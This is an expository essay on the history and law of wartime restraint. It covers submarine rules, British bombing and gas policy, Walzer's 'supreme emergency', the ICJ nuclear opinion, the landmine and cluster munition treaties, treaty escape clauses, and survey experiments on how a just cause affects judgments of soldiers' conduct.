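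Mallison and Mallison's reading would mean that the Protocol survived the war intact but protects very few ships, while Tucker's would mean that the major navies ignored a rule protecting nearly all ships. Sailors would have been in much the same danger under either reading. Holwitt argues that the United States did more than Germany to end the civilian status of merchant crews, because governments had presented unrestricted warfare as illegal except in reprisal until the United States waged it without provocation from Japanese submarines. He also reports that Nimitz expected the United States to wage unrestricted warfare again in future wars.

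Modern manuals have moved some way towards the wartime practice. The San Remo Manual lets a submarine attack an enemy merchant ship that sails in an enemy convoy, refuses to stop, carries troops or has weapons that could damage a warship. It also allows attacks on enemy merchant ships that make "an effective contribution to military action", for example by carrying military materials. Holwitt doubts that any nuclear submarine commander would give up stealth to stop and search the ships that remain protected. The lawyer Howard Levie, quoted by Harbin, thought that pressure from neutral states might make navies comply in a smaller war, but that navies would again find reasons not to in a third world war.

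The US Navy's handbook for commanders goes further than the San Remo Manual. The 2017 edition, as Harbin describes it, restates the duty to look after survivors and then lists the circumstances that release a submarine from the usual precautions. One exception applies when the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into an effort that fights, supports or sustains the war, and following the Protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. The side that wants to use this exception decides whether its conditions are met. In a long war between industrial countries, it would probably cover almost any enemy merchant ship.

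## Poison gas and city bombing, 1939 to 1945

Britain entered the Second World War intending to spare German civilians from bombing and not to use poison gas first. By early 1942 it was setting out to burn German cities. It never used gas against Germany, although its leaders considered doing so in 1940 and 1944. Britain had the same enemy and the same defensive cause throughout, so sympathy for that cause cannot explain why it abandoned one restraint and kept the other. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds a similar contrast across the twentieth century, with states generally following treaties on chemical weapons while limits on targeting civilians generally failed.

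### The rules on bombing

In 1939 no treaty written for bomber aircraft was in force among the major powers. The 1907 Hague rules on land war forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", but governments disagreed about whether a town with an arms factory counted as undefended. In 1923 a commission of jurists from six countries drafted rules for air warfare that banned bombing meant to terrorize civilians and limited attacks to military objectives. The draft also required crews to spare any military objective they could not hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately.

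No government ratified the draft. According to *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, Gray's study of the law behind the British bomber offensive, Britain was among the states most opposed to it. J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official who had helped negotiate the rules, wrote afterwards that "the cities will be bombed, whatever rule is laid down". He wanted rules to regulate bombing because he expected belligerents to ignore an outright ban.

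Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain conceded in 1938 that there was no agreed code for air war, but said three principles still applied. Deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, targets had to be identifiable military objectives, and crews had to take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. When Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on the understanding that their opponents would observe the same rule. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Each could therefore consider itself released once it decided the other side had broken the promise.

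### How Britain came to bomb cities

At first, Britain's need for sympathy was a reason to obey the limits on bombing. In September 1938 the Air Council told Bomber Command to attack only targets that were military "on the narrowest interpretation of the term". It wanted to avoid giving Germany a pretext for retaliation or alienating neutral opinion, presumably meaning American opinion. The Chief of the Air Staff doubted that the limits would last, but wrote that Britain could not be the first "to take the gloves off".

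In May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the War Cabinet loosened the limits by allowing attacks on oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977) reports that a June directive still told crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By Walzer's account, Bomber Command told crews in November, after the German raid on Coventry, simply to aim at the centre of a city. The historian Tami Biddle, in the interview *Morality of British area bombing*, identifies the Mannheim raid of 16 December 1940 as the first in which the British targeted a city as such.

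British leaders at first defended these raids as reprisals for the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities. But Churchill, who had become prime minister in May, was not trying to negotiate a return to restraint. He said that if Londoners could vote on a mutual ban on bombing cities, most would reject it. He may have misjudged them, since in a 1941 poll only 45 percent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in some barely bombed northern counties. Nationally, though, opinion had hardened. The public was evenly divided on bombing German civilians in October 1940, but by April 1941, 55 percent approved and 36 percent disapproved, according to Bunk's *Defeating Death Only With Death*.

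The second, practical reason was that British bombers could survive over Germany only at night, when their crews could seldom find anything smaller than a large town. A 1941 study found that, of the aircraft that attacked their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Bombers were Britain's only way to strike Germany itself. Until they became more accurate, Britain could either keep them for defence and for supporting its armies or choose targets large enough to hit.

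The Air Ministry directive of February 1942, quoted on the documentary page *Area bombing*, told Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population", and industrial workers in particular. A further instruction specified that the aiming points were "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". The following month 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck. According to the Canadian government's *The Crucible of War, 1939-1945*, Arthur Harris, the new head of Bomber Command, picked the old port partly because its narrow streets and timbered houses would burn well. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

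Britain never announced that it had abandoned the rule. Officials stretched the definition of a military target from the factory to the district around it, and then to the workers who lived there. They argued over how to apply the rule, and each step looked small after the one before. Ministers kept to the old language in public. In December 1944 the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Britain chose its targets to destroy Germany's power to wage war (Hansard 1944). Surveys that year found that the overwhelming majority of Britons believed the raids were aimed only at military targets. The government had kept up this fiction largely because it feared that the public would not support deliberate attacks on civilians, so the norm still had some force even while Bomber Command was breaking it.

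Germany's own raids and the bombers' inaccuracy are enough to explain the change in policy. Sympathy for the Allied cause probably had more influence on how people judged the bombing afterwards. In *Targeting the city*, the historian Charles Maier observes that German commentators were reluctant to seem to excuse the Third Reich, while Americans found it hard to criticize those who had fought "the good war". But victory also protected the Allies, and the Nuremberg judges convicted no German leader for air raids on cities either.

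### Gas on the beaches and gas on the Ruhr

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Britain and several other powers joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

On 15 June 1940, less than two weeks after the evacuation from Dunkirk, General Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed breaking that promise if Germany invaded. He thought troops crowded on a landing beach would be a splendid target for gas sprayed from aircraft. He wrote that Britain should use whatever gave it the best chance, because its existence was at stake and its enemy recognized no rules. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay date July 6 1944* reproduces much of the argument from the official files.

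Dill's colleagues objected. The Director of Home Defence warned that by using gas Britain would gain only a minor tactical surprise and throw away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and that German retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Major General Henderson, Dill's own chief of staff, replied that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

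Churchill sided with Dill. On 30 June he wrote that Britain had no need to wait for Germany to use gas first, and asked whether drenching any German foothold with mustard gas would help. By 28 September he sounded more cautious, at least about German civilians: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes this instruction. Its list of targets, for use only after a German gas attack, again begins with the landing beaches. It is unclear whether Churchill would still have used gas first against an invasion. The Germans never landed, so Britain did not face the situation in 1940 in which it was most likely to abandon its restraint.

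In May 1942 Churchill publicly promised that Britain would use gas only if Germany did, and threatened to retaliate if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Two years later, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether Britain would benefit from using gas first. He wrote that he would first want it shown either that using gas was "life or death for us" or that it would shorten the war by a year. He imagined drenching the cities of the Ruhr with gas so that most of their people would need constant medical attention.

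In his minute of 6 July 1944, Churchill also argued against the restraint on gas by pointing out that the restraint on bombing cities had failed. In the previous war, he wrote, people had accepted gas and regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden, and now they accepted the bombing and regarded gas as forbidden. He called this "simply a question of fashion". The air planners kept reinterpreting what counted as a military target, whereas Churchill disputed the ban on gas itself. The chiefs advised against using gas, and on 29 July he gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

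### Why Britain did not use it

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation, and it deterred both sides. Churchill thought it was the only reason Germany had not used gas against the Normandy landings. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything in the British stockpile. The Allies had no nerve agents, but von Hippel (2022), an environmental health scientist who has written a history of chemical weapons, recounts that the chemist Otto Ambros persuaded Hitler in 1943 that they did and could make more.

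Poor preparation mattered mainly at the beginning of the war. Churchill was so angry about the slow growth of the gas stockpile that he wanted those responsible "beaten up", and in October 1940 he demanded to know why one of the main gas plants was not running at full capacity. By 1944 the size of the stockpile was no longer a constraint. Cherwell calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles.

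The chiefs of staff were still reluctant. They did not expect gas to be decisive, and it could have hindered the Allied armies' advance. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, stresses that their report rejected gas on purely military grounds, and credits mutual deterrence for the absence of gas from the battlefield. The report is good evidence of what the chiefs were willing to put in writing, but it is weaker evidence that the norm against gas did not matter, because Churchill had told them to leave morality out and had already mocked "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists."

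Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, argue that deterrence cannot be the whole explanation. The United States did not use gas against Japan even though it faced no threat of retaliation in kind and gas would have given it a clear military advantage. Italy's conduct supports the deterrence explanation, since it had joined the Protocol but still gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, when they could not retaliate in kind. Deterrence was probably the main reason Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other, while the ban meant that officers had to make a special case for using it.

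The British public also accepted city bombing more readily than gas, even while under attack and sure of its cause. A government report on opinion during the flying-bomb attacks, reproduced in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, found that some people wanted to retaliate with gas or British flying bombs. Most seemed opposed, if only because such reprisals might divert aircraft from military targets. According to the report, nobody would object to even heavier bombing of German cities.

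### Legro's comparison of the three restraints

*Which Norms Matter?*, a 1997 paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, compared how the interwar limits on submarine attacks, bombing and gas held up in the Second World War. Legro graded each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. By those measures, the submarine rule should have held up best and the limits on bombing worst. But the submarine rule collapsed first, the limits on bombing lasted a little longer, and the ban on gas survived.

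Legro found a better explanation in organizational culture, the beliefs about how to fight that each armed service had developed in peacetime. These beliefs shaped what the service planned, bought and trained for. Services challenged norms that restricted their preferred methods and mostly left other norms alone. The German navy had built its submarine force around attacking trade, while the Royal Navy thought mainly in terms of battleships and was slower to abandon the submarine rule. The Royal Air Force believed that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war. Neither the British nor the German army had built its way of fighting around gas.

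Britain and Germany both eventually bombed cities, and neither used gas on the battlefield against the other. The habits of their armed services fit that pattern much better than the justice of either side's cause does. If a sympathetic cause were decisive, Britain should have found all three rules about equally easy to break, and Germany should have found it harder than Britain did.

But Legro was explaining what governments did, and sympathy may matter more to how others reacted. His explanation also overlaps with the norm he compares it with, because officers' dislike of gas came partly from its reputation after the First World War. In his reply to Dill, Henderson objected on moral as well as military grounds. The American submarine order of 1941 also fits Legro's explanation poorly, because it went against the US Navy's peacetime plans for its submarines.

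### Churchill and Norwegian neutrality

Long before he wanted to use gas, Churchill had argued in general terms that defenders should be allowed to break the law. In the first winter of the war, he was the minister in charge of the navy. Germany depended on Swedish iron ore, and when the Baltic froze, ships carried the ore down the Norwegian coast inside neutral waters, where the British navy could not lawfully stop them. Churchill wanted to mine those waters to force the ships out to sea.

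Churchill (1939) made the argument in a note to the Cabinet dated 16 December, which Walzer quotes and examines. Churchill wrote that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law and to protect small countries, and that a German victory would be fatal to them all. He concluded that Britain had a right, and even a duty, to set aside temporarily some of the laws it was trying to uphold. Germany, he argued, should not benefit both from breaking the law and from its opponents' respect for it. "Small nations must not tie our hands," he wrote, and "Humanity, rather than legality, must be our guide."

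The complaint about unfairness was common in the government. Eden, then Dominions Secretary, told the Australian prime minister early in 1940 that Germany kept breaking the law at sea while benefiting from Britain's "scrupulous observance" of it. Even so, the Cabinet resisted Churchill for months, partly because of the Foreign Office's arguments about neutrality. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had been preparing an invasion, landed in Norway the next day.

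Walzer accepts much of Churchill's description of the war but rejects his conclusion. The laws of neutrality mainly protected Norwegians, who had attacked nobody, and Germany benefited only indirectly. Britain's cause, however just, gave it no right to risk Norwegian lives. The mining was also not a last resort, since the Allied armies had barely fought and Britain was looking for a quick success. Walzer adds that it makes little sense to talk of suspending people's rights "for a time" when they may die as a result.

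### Supreme emergency

Churchill's note also contained the phrase "supreme emergency", which Walzer turned into a doctrine with strict limits. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Ordinary military defeat does not qualify. The government must also have no other reasonable way to avert the danger. Even then, the victims keep their rights, and leaders who override those rights must accept that they have killed innocent people.

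Walzer thinks that Britain met these conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Germany was winning everywhere and bombers were the only offensive weapon Britain had. He describes Britain as wagering a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. By July 1942 Churchill was writing that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other possibilities, and Walzer concludes that the bombing of cities should have stopped then. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died later, when the main argument for bombing was that it would shorten the war. Walzer does not accept that as an excuse for those raids or for the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

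Even during those two years, bombing was at best a very uncertain way to prevent a German victory, because most crews could not get within five miles of their target. Walzer replies that leaders had to act on the odds as they saw them, and that the worse the outlook was without bombing, the easier bombing was to justify. This reasoning makes the exception depend heavily on what frightened leaders believe.

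Philosophers have also accused Walzer of inconsistency. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, reports their objection that the exception contradicts Walzer's criticism of utilitarianism, of the view that morality has no place in war, and of terrorism by non-state groups. If a state may kill civilians to save its community, it is hard to see why a stateless people facing destruction may not. Lund defends Walzer, arguing that the exception is narrow and fits Walzer's view that political communities have special value.

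Primoratz (2010) notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists reject the exception altogether and treat the protection of civilians as absolute. He would narrow it further, allowing attacks on civilians only to prevent what he calls a moral disaster, such as the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. The loss of political independence would not be enough.

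Each state also judges for itself whether the exception applies. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether the exception must be open to our enemies as well. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made a similar plea in August 1914, when he admitted to parliament that invading neutral Belgium broke international law and said that "necessity knows no law". Walzer considers the form of that argument sound but denies that there was an emergency, because Germany's survival was not at stake. By his reckoning, Churchill was also wrong to call Britain's position a supreme emergency in December 1939, about six months before it became one.

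## Treaties written without an exception for self-defence, 1977 to 2010

In 1977, the year Walzer published *Just and Unjust Wars*, governments meeting in Geneva finished a treaty that made no exception for supreme emergencies. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I, expanded the protection of civilians and other victims of war. Its preamble states the principle of equal application, under which states must apply the rules fully "in all circumstances", with no adverse distinction based on how the conflict began or on "the causes espoused by or attributed to the Parties".

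The Protocol does take some account of why a war is fought. Article 1 extends it to wars in which peoples fight colonial domination, foreign occupation or racist regimes. The governments fighting these wars had usually treated them as internal matters. If the government has joined the Protocol, the movement fighting it can bring the rules of international war into force by formally promising to follow them. The rules then bind the movement and the government equally, even if one side's cause is just.

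The Protocol is also hard to leave in a crisis. A state must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting or occupation is over and the people the treaty protects have been released or have returned home.

### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court responded in 1996 with *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice and does not settle a dispute between states. All the judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with the laws of war. By eleven votes to three they found no comprehensive ban on the weapons. They split seven to seven on the main conclusion, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui,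 carried it with his casting vote.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the laws of war, but they did not have enough information to be certain that every possible use would break them. They also felt they could not ignore each state's right to survive, or the policy of nuclear deterrence that many states had followed for decades.

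The opinion thus left open the possibility that a state's reason for fighting affects which weapons it may use. The 1977 preamble seems to rule this out. The Court's test resembles Walzer's supreme emergency but is looser in one respect, because a state can cease to exist through annexation without its people being enslaved or massacred.

The judges disagreed about what the Court had decided. Raymond Ranjeva, who voted for the conclusion, wrote that the laws of war apply whether a state is the victim or the aggressor, and denied that the Court had endorsed an exception for extreme self-defence. Carl-August Fleischhauer, who also voted for it, thought the Court should have gone further and recognized nuclear weapons as a possible last resort for a victim of attack. Guilbert Guillaume voted against it but interpreted it most permissively, arguing that if the law gives no guidance in such a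 case, states remain free to act as they think fit. Abdul Koroma, another dissenter, objected that the Court had let the states that might want to use these weapons judge for themselves whether they could.

The judges dissented for different reasons, so the tie does not mean that half the Court wanted an exception for defenders. Koroma and Christopher Weeramantry thought any use of nuclear weapons unlawful, while Stephen Schwebel dissented partly because he thought some threats or uses were clearly lawful.

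The opinion gives only limited support to defenders who want other weapons. No general treaty prohibited the weapon the Court was considering, and the Court noted that states had outlawed other weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. If a treaty bans a weapon by name and in all circumstances, the weapon's legality in self-defence is much less uncertain.

### The ban on landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. In 1980 governments agreed on a protocol that restricted mines without banning them. According to a paper published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the protocol limited their use only "where feasible", which put the needs of armies ahead of civilians' lives and limbs. An officer who needed a minefield quickly could usually decide that a precaution was not feasible. Campaigners had therefore already seen that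 the people laying mines could avoid the limits if they judged the exceptions themselves.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. According to the Red Cross history *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, the Austrians drew heavily on disarmament law, which typically forbids states to own a weapon as well as to use it. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* described a later draft as fewer than ten pages long, compared with 172 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That draft contained no exceptions for particular types of mine or for using mines under certain conditions.

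The final treaty is usually called the Mine Ban Treaty. Each state bound by it promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stockpile within four years, though it may keep the minimum number of mines it needs to train people to find and clear them, and it may transfer mines for destruction. Article 19 forbids reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from part of the treaty when it joins.

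A state party can still leave. Under Article 20, it must send a full explanation to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and its withdrawal takes effect after six months. Nobody can reject the explanation. But if the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. For example, if a government that expects an invasion gives notice in January, its neighbour attacks in May, and they are still at war in July, the government may not lay anti-personnel mines until the war ends.

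The clause applies equally to attacker and victim. It gives a government that fears attack a reason to withdraw while it is still at peace, as the Baltic states, Finland and Poland did in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine, already at war, announced a suspension instead. The drafters presumably accepted the risk of early withdrawals because a ban that lapsed when war broke out would protect hardly anyone.

### Why campaigners refused an exception for Korea

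The United States joined the negotiations only for the last round, in Oslo in September 1997. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, the American delegation proposed five changes as a single package: an exception for Korea, a waiver for systems that mix anti-personnel with anti-tank mines, an optional nine-year delay, an opt-out clause and permission to make reservations. Salon (1997) reported that the opt-out would have let victims of aggression withdraw from the treaty after six months.

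That last request was for a self-judged exception, meaning that the party wishing to use it decides whether its condition has been met. The final treaty does the reverse by preventing a state under attack from completing its withdrawal.

President Bill Clinton focused on Korea when he announced that he would not sign the landmine treaty. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), he said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans only 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. He added that the troops were there under a United Nations mandate, that the mines lay in clearly marked fields along a border strip without villages, and that "there is no place like it in the world."

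This was about as strong a case for an exception as any government could make. South Korea was a potential victim of attack, an international mandate supported its defence, and the mines were unlikely to hurt civilians if they stayed in place. A South Korean official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* argued that the mines saved lives by deterring the North.

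Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reported that campaigners feared the American amendments would set a precedent for other governments. Korea's border is unusual, but many governments have a dangerous neighbour and can describe their own frontier as unusual. If the conference had accepted the argument about Korea, it would have needed a reason to reject similar arguments from others. Critics of the American proposals told RFE/RL (1997) that any exemption would undermine the purpose of the conference.

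They also doubted that the mines were necessary. *US Lauds, but Thwarts, Diana's Call for Mine Ban*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted a Pentagon report from that May which found that effective alternatives "should be feasible". The article suggested replacing the Korean mines with more multiple rocket launchers. That suggestion looks worse now, because the standard American rocket for those launchers in 1997 was a cluster munition that scattered hundreds of bomblets.

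Any wartime exception would also have to let members keep stockpiles or factories in peacetime, because a state can use mines in an emergency only if it already has them or can make them quickly. Since any member might one day be invaded, all of them could claim the right to keep mines, and the treaty would then restrict only their use.

The dispute over mixed systems was different because it was partly about definitions. The treaty does not count an anti-vehicle mine as an anti-personnel mine just because it has a device that explodes when someone tampers with it. The American systems scattered small separate mines to keep soldiers away from the anti-tank mines. Clinton called the whole package an anti-tank weapon and complained that the treaty allowed other countries' designs but not the American one. His complaint about uneven treatment had some merit, but a separate mine that kills a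 person who walks near it is hard to describe as anything but an anti-personnel mine.

The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States had no veto. On 17 September the US delegation admitted that it had not found enough support, and 89 countries adopted the text. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ottawa Treaty*, 162 states had joined by August 2025, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan had never done so.

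The refusal probably cost the treaty an American signature, since Clinton said that the offer made at Oslo still stood. But on the day he rejected the treaty, he ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that the United States could stop using all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones, outside Korea by 2003, and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. These were only targets, but they show that a strict rule can put pressure on a government that refuses to join it.

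### Cluster munitions and fighting beside allies

Eleven years later, the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) copied much of this design. It contains the same promise of "never under any circumstances", the same ban on reservations and the same rule on withdrawal. Negotiators adopted it in Dublin, and it entered into force in August 2010. Lithuania, which was at peace, used the withdrawal rule to leave in 2025.

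The Convention on Cluster Munitions makes exceptions for certain designs, but not for users with a good cause. It does not ban a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. An inspector can check these features without deciding who started a war. They also relate directly to the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

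The convention does make one large political allowance, for alliances. Many of its members expected to fight beside the United States, which had not joined. Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, "notwithstanding" the main prohibitions. Members still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use where they have exclusive control over the choice of munitions. An officer from a member state could apparently call for an American air strike that might use cluster bombs, if an American chose the munitions.

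Governments disagreed during the negotiations about how joint operations fit with the convention's ban on assisting anyone in a prohibited act, and the text did not settle the question. Human Rights Watch (2010) argues that a member may join an operation only if its role does not amount to assistance, because the convention aims to end the suffering from cluster munitions "for all time". Others have argued that the ban on assistance does not apply during joint operations.

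The wording supports this second reading more than Human Rights Watch acknowledges. Article 21 overrides the main prohibitions, including the ban on assistance, and its list of acts that remain forbidden does not mention assistance. But it also requires members to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using the weapons, and it would be odd for a government to do that while helping them plan a cluster attack.

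In 2015 the members adopted a plan of action at a conference in Dubrovnik. The British campaign group Article 36 points out that the plan commits them to condemning documented use "by any actor" and links this commitment to Article 21. The members thus promised to criticize allies as well as enemies, even though the convention lets them fight beside allies who use the weapon.

### The case for letting states escape

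Many scholars of treaty design would regard these bans as too rigid. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, set out the classic argument for escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the agreement. Almost all international trade agreements contain some form of escape clause, because governments that promise low tariffs cannot foresee when a struggling domestic industry will put irresistible pressure on them to raise tariffs.

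In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the escape clause. They then set trade barriers over many rounds, and in each round an unexpected shock raises or lowers the political pressure for protection. A government under severe pressure can pay the penalty, protect its industry for one round and then go back to cooperating. The other government does not retaliate, because it may need the same relief later.

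Whether an escape clause helps depends on the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, a government facing a severe shock abandons the agreement altogether. A moderate penalty makes an agreement easier to conclude and helps it last longer than one without an escape clause. An institution must still verify that a state using the clause has borne the penalty.

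Payment may not be the only way to prevent abuse. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* says governments used the emergency clause of the main postwar trade agreement 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while the compensation meant to restrain them dwindled to almost nothing. Governments came to rely on conditions that a state invoking the clause had to prove it met, and that others could challenge. When the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, for example, other countries challenged them at the World Trade Organization. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* likewise treats approval requirements and notice periods as ways to stop states from exploiting flexible treaties.

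Human rights treaties are a closer comparison, because some of them let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. One study that Helfer describes found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses formally. Another found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties never allow them to suspend, but found no such increase in democracies. This evidence suggests that an exception for self-defence might do little harm where courts and voters can restrain the government, but would give other governments an excuse.

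For landmines, the theory suggests a ban that a state could suspend after an invasion if it recorded every minefield, reported its use of mines and paid to clear them. Such a treaty might have attracted more of the countries that most wanted to keep mines. It might also have given nervous members an alternative to leaving for good.

But the argument transfers badly from tariffs to weapons. The penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model works because a government expects to be there in later rounds and wants its partners' cooperation. A government that fears destruction has little reason to care about paying for mine clearance in ten years. Nothing really compensates a farmer who loses a leg to a mine, either, whereas a state can compensate a foreign exporter for a tariff fairly exactly.

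A self-defence exception would also be difficult to check. Somebody would have to decide during the war which side was the victim, and the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any finding against themselves or their allies. A narrow test, such as whether foreign troops had entered a state's recognized territory, would be easier to check than a claim that the state's survival was at stake. But it would not help a government that wanted to lay mines before an invasion, when they are most useful.

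### Ten states with one exception

An invented example shows how quickly a self-judged exception could come into use. Suppose ten states have joined a ban, and each has a 5 percent chance in any year of deciding that it is in enough danger to use the exception. If these decisions are independent between states and from year to year, the chance that none uses it in a given year is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Over five years, that chance rises to about 92 percent.

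Even if each government expected to use an exception only rarely, at least one would almost certainly use it within a few years. Campaigners could therefore reasonably refuse an exception even to a government they trusted, because every other government would have the same right.

Among other simplifications, the example treats governments' fears as independent, although states that border the same aggressor tend to become alarmed together. If all ten always acted at the same moment, the chance of any use would fall to 5 percent in one year and about 23 percent over five, but all ten would then suspend the ban at once. Real cases probably lie between full independence and this extreme, and one state's decision may make others more willing to follow. Rosendorff and Milner also assume independent shocks to keep their model simple. They expect related shocks to leave their main result intact,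 but they have in mind events such as a rise in the price of an input rather than a military threat to several countries.

The 5 percent could also change. If a heavy penalty or a strict check cut it to 1 percent, the chance of at least one use would fall to about 10 percent in a year and 39 percent over five years. The example gives every use equal weight, although a well-documented suspension that ends with the war might do a ban little lasting harm.

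Without an exception for self-defence, some governments would obey the ban and fight without the weapon. Others would break it, leave the treaty while still at peace, or never join. If enough of them left for good, a strict treaty could protect fewer people than one whose members occasionally suspended it.

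## What the public excuses: experiments from 2019 to 2026

The governments that drafted Additional Protocol I in 1977 agreed that the rules of war apply equally to both sides, whatever their causes. Two American political scientists, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, wanted to know whether ordinary people agree. In August 2014 they had the polling firm YouGov show 750 American adults a news story about a war between two invented countries, Eastland and Westria. They published the results in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019).

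### The same attack for two causes

Each person read one of five versions of the story. In one, Eastland invades Westria without provocation, seizes its two largest oil fields and kills 500 soldiers in an assault on a military base. In another, Westria invades first, and Eastland makes an identical assault in its counterattack. Neither version reports any civilian deaths. To make clear who was in the wrong, the stories quote Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and an independent legal expert condemning the invasion.

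Another version kept the unprovoked invasion but replaced Eastland's enthusiastic volunteers with reluctant conscripts. The remaining two repeated the original pair but added a war crime in which Eastland's soldiers, after capturing the base, execute 48 unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers, and leave their bodies in a ditch.

Sagan and Valentino then asked whether the soldiers who carried out the attack had acted ethically, and whether Westria would be justified in seeking to imprison or execute them after the war. The table shows the percentage who agreed in the four versions with volunteer soldiers.

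| Eastland's soldiers in the story | Acted ethically | Westria would be justified in seeking prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressors, no civilians killed | 22.0 | 56.9 |
| Defenders, no civilians killed | 62.8 | 21.7 |
| Aggressors, 48 civilians executed | 16.5 | 73.1 |
| Defenders, 48 civilians executed | 34.4 | 50.6 |

Almost three times as many people approved of the soldiers when they were defending their country as when they were invading another, although they had done the same thing. Conscription made no significant difference, and 18.5 percent thought the reluctant conscripts had acted ethically. Many people also wanted to punish soldiers merely for fighting on the wrong side. Among those who read about volunteers who invaded without killing any civilians, 40.6 percent would have let Westria execute the soldiers.

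Even after the massacre, the defenders' just cause made readers more lenient. Sagan and Valentino found that 43 percent of readers wanted no punishment for defenders who had executed civilians, against 18.5 percent for aggressors who had done the same. In their summary they give the first figure as half, because they include people who rejected prison but would have allowed execution. Only about 150 people read each version, so sampling error could change the 24.5-point gap by about ten points either way, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

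Sagan and Valentino call this a "rally around the cause" effect, in which people put aside their doubts about how soldiers behave because they think the soldiers are on the right side. The name adapts "rally around the flag", in which people support a war despite their doubts once their country is fighting it. The respondents had no ties to Eastland, so patriotism cannot explain the result.

In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Sagan suggested that the cause is moral licensing, in which people who believe that someone is generally good judge that person's later conduct more kindly, as many do with police officers. A desire for revenge may also contribute. Among people who read about defenders committing the massacre, supporters of the death penalty for murder were twice as likely as its opponents to say that the soldiers had acted ethically.

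But Sagan and Valentino overstate the case when they write that most Americans put a just cause above virtually everything else. The massacre cut approval of the defenders by 28 points and approval of the aggressors by less than 6. It also raised support for imprisoning the defenders by 29 points, compared with 16 for the aggressors. Part of the gap arises because the defenders started with much higher approval, while the aggressors had little to lose. Still, people thought much less of the defenders for what they had done.

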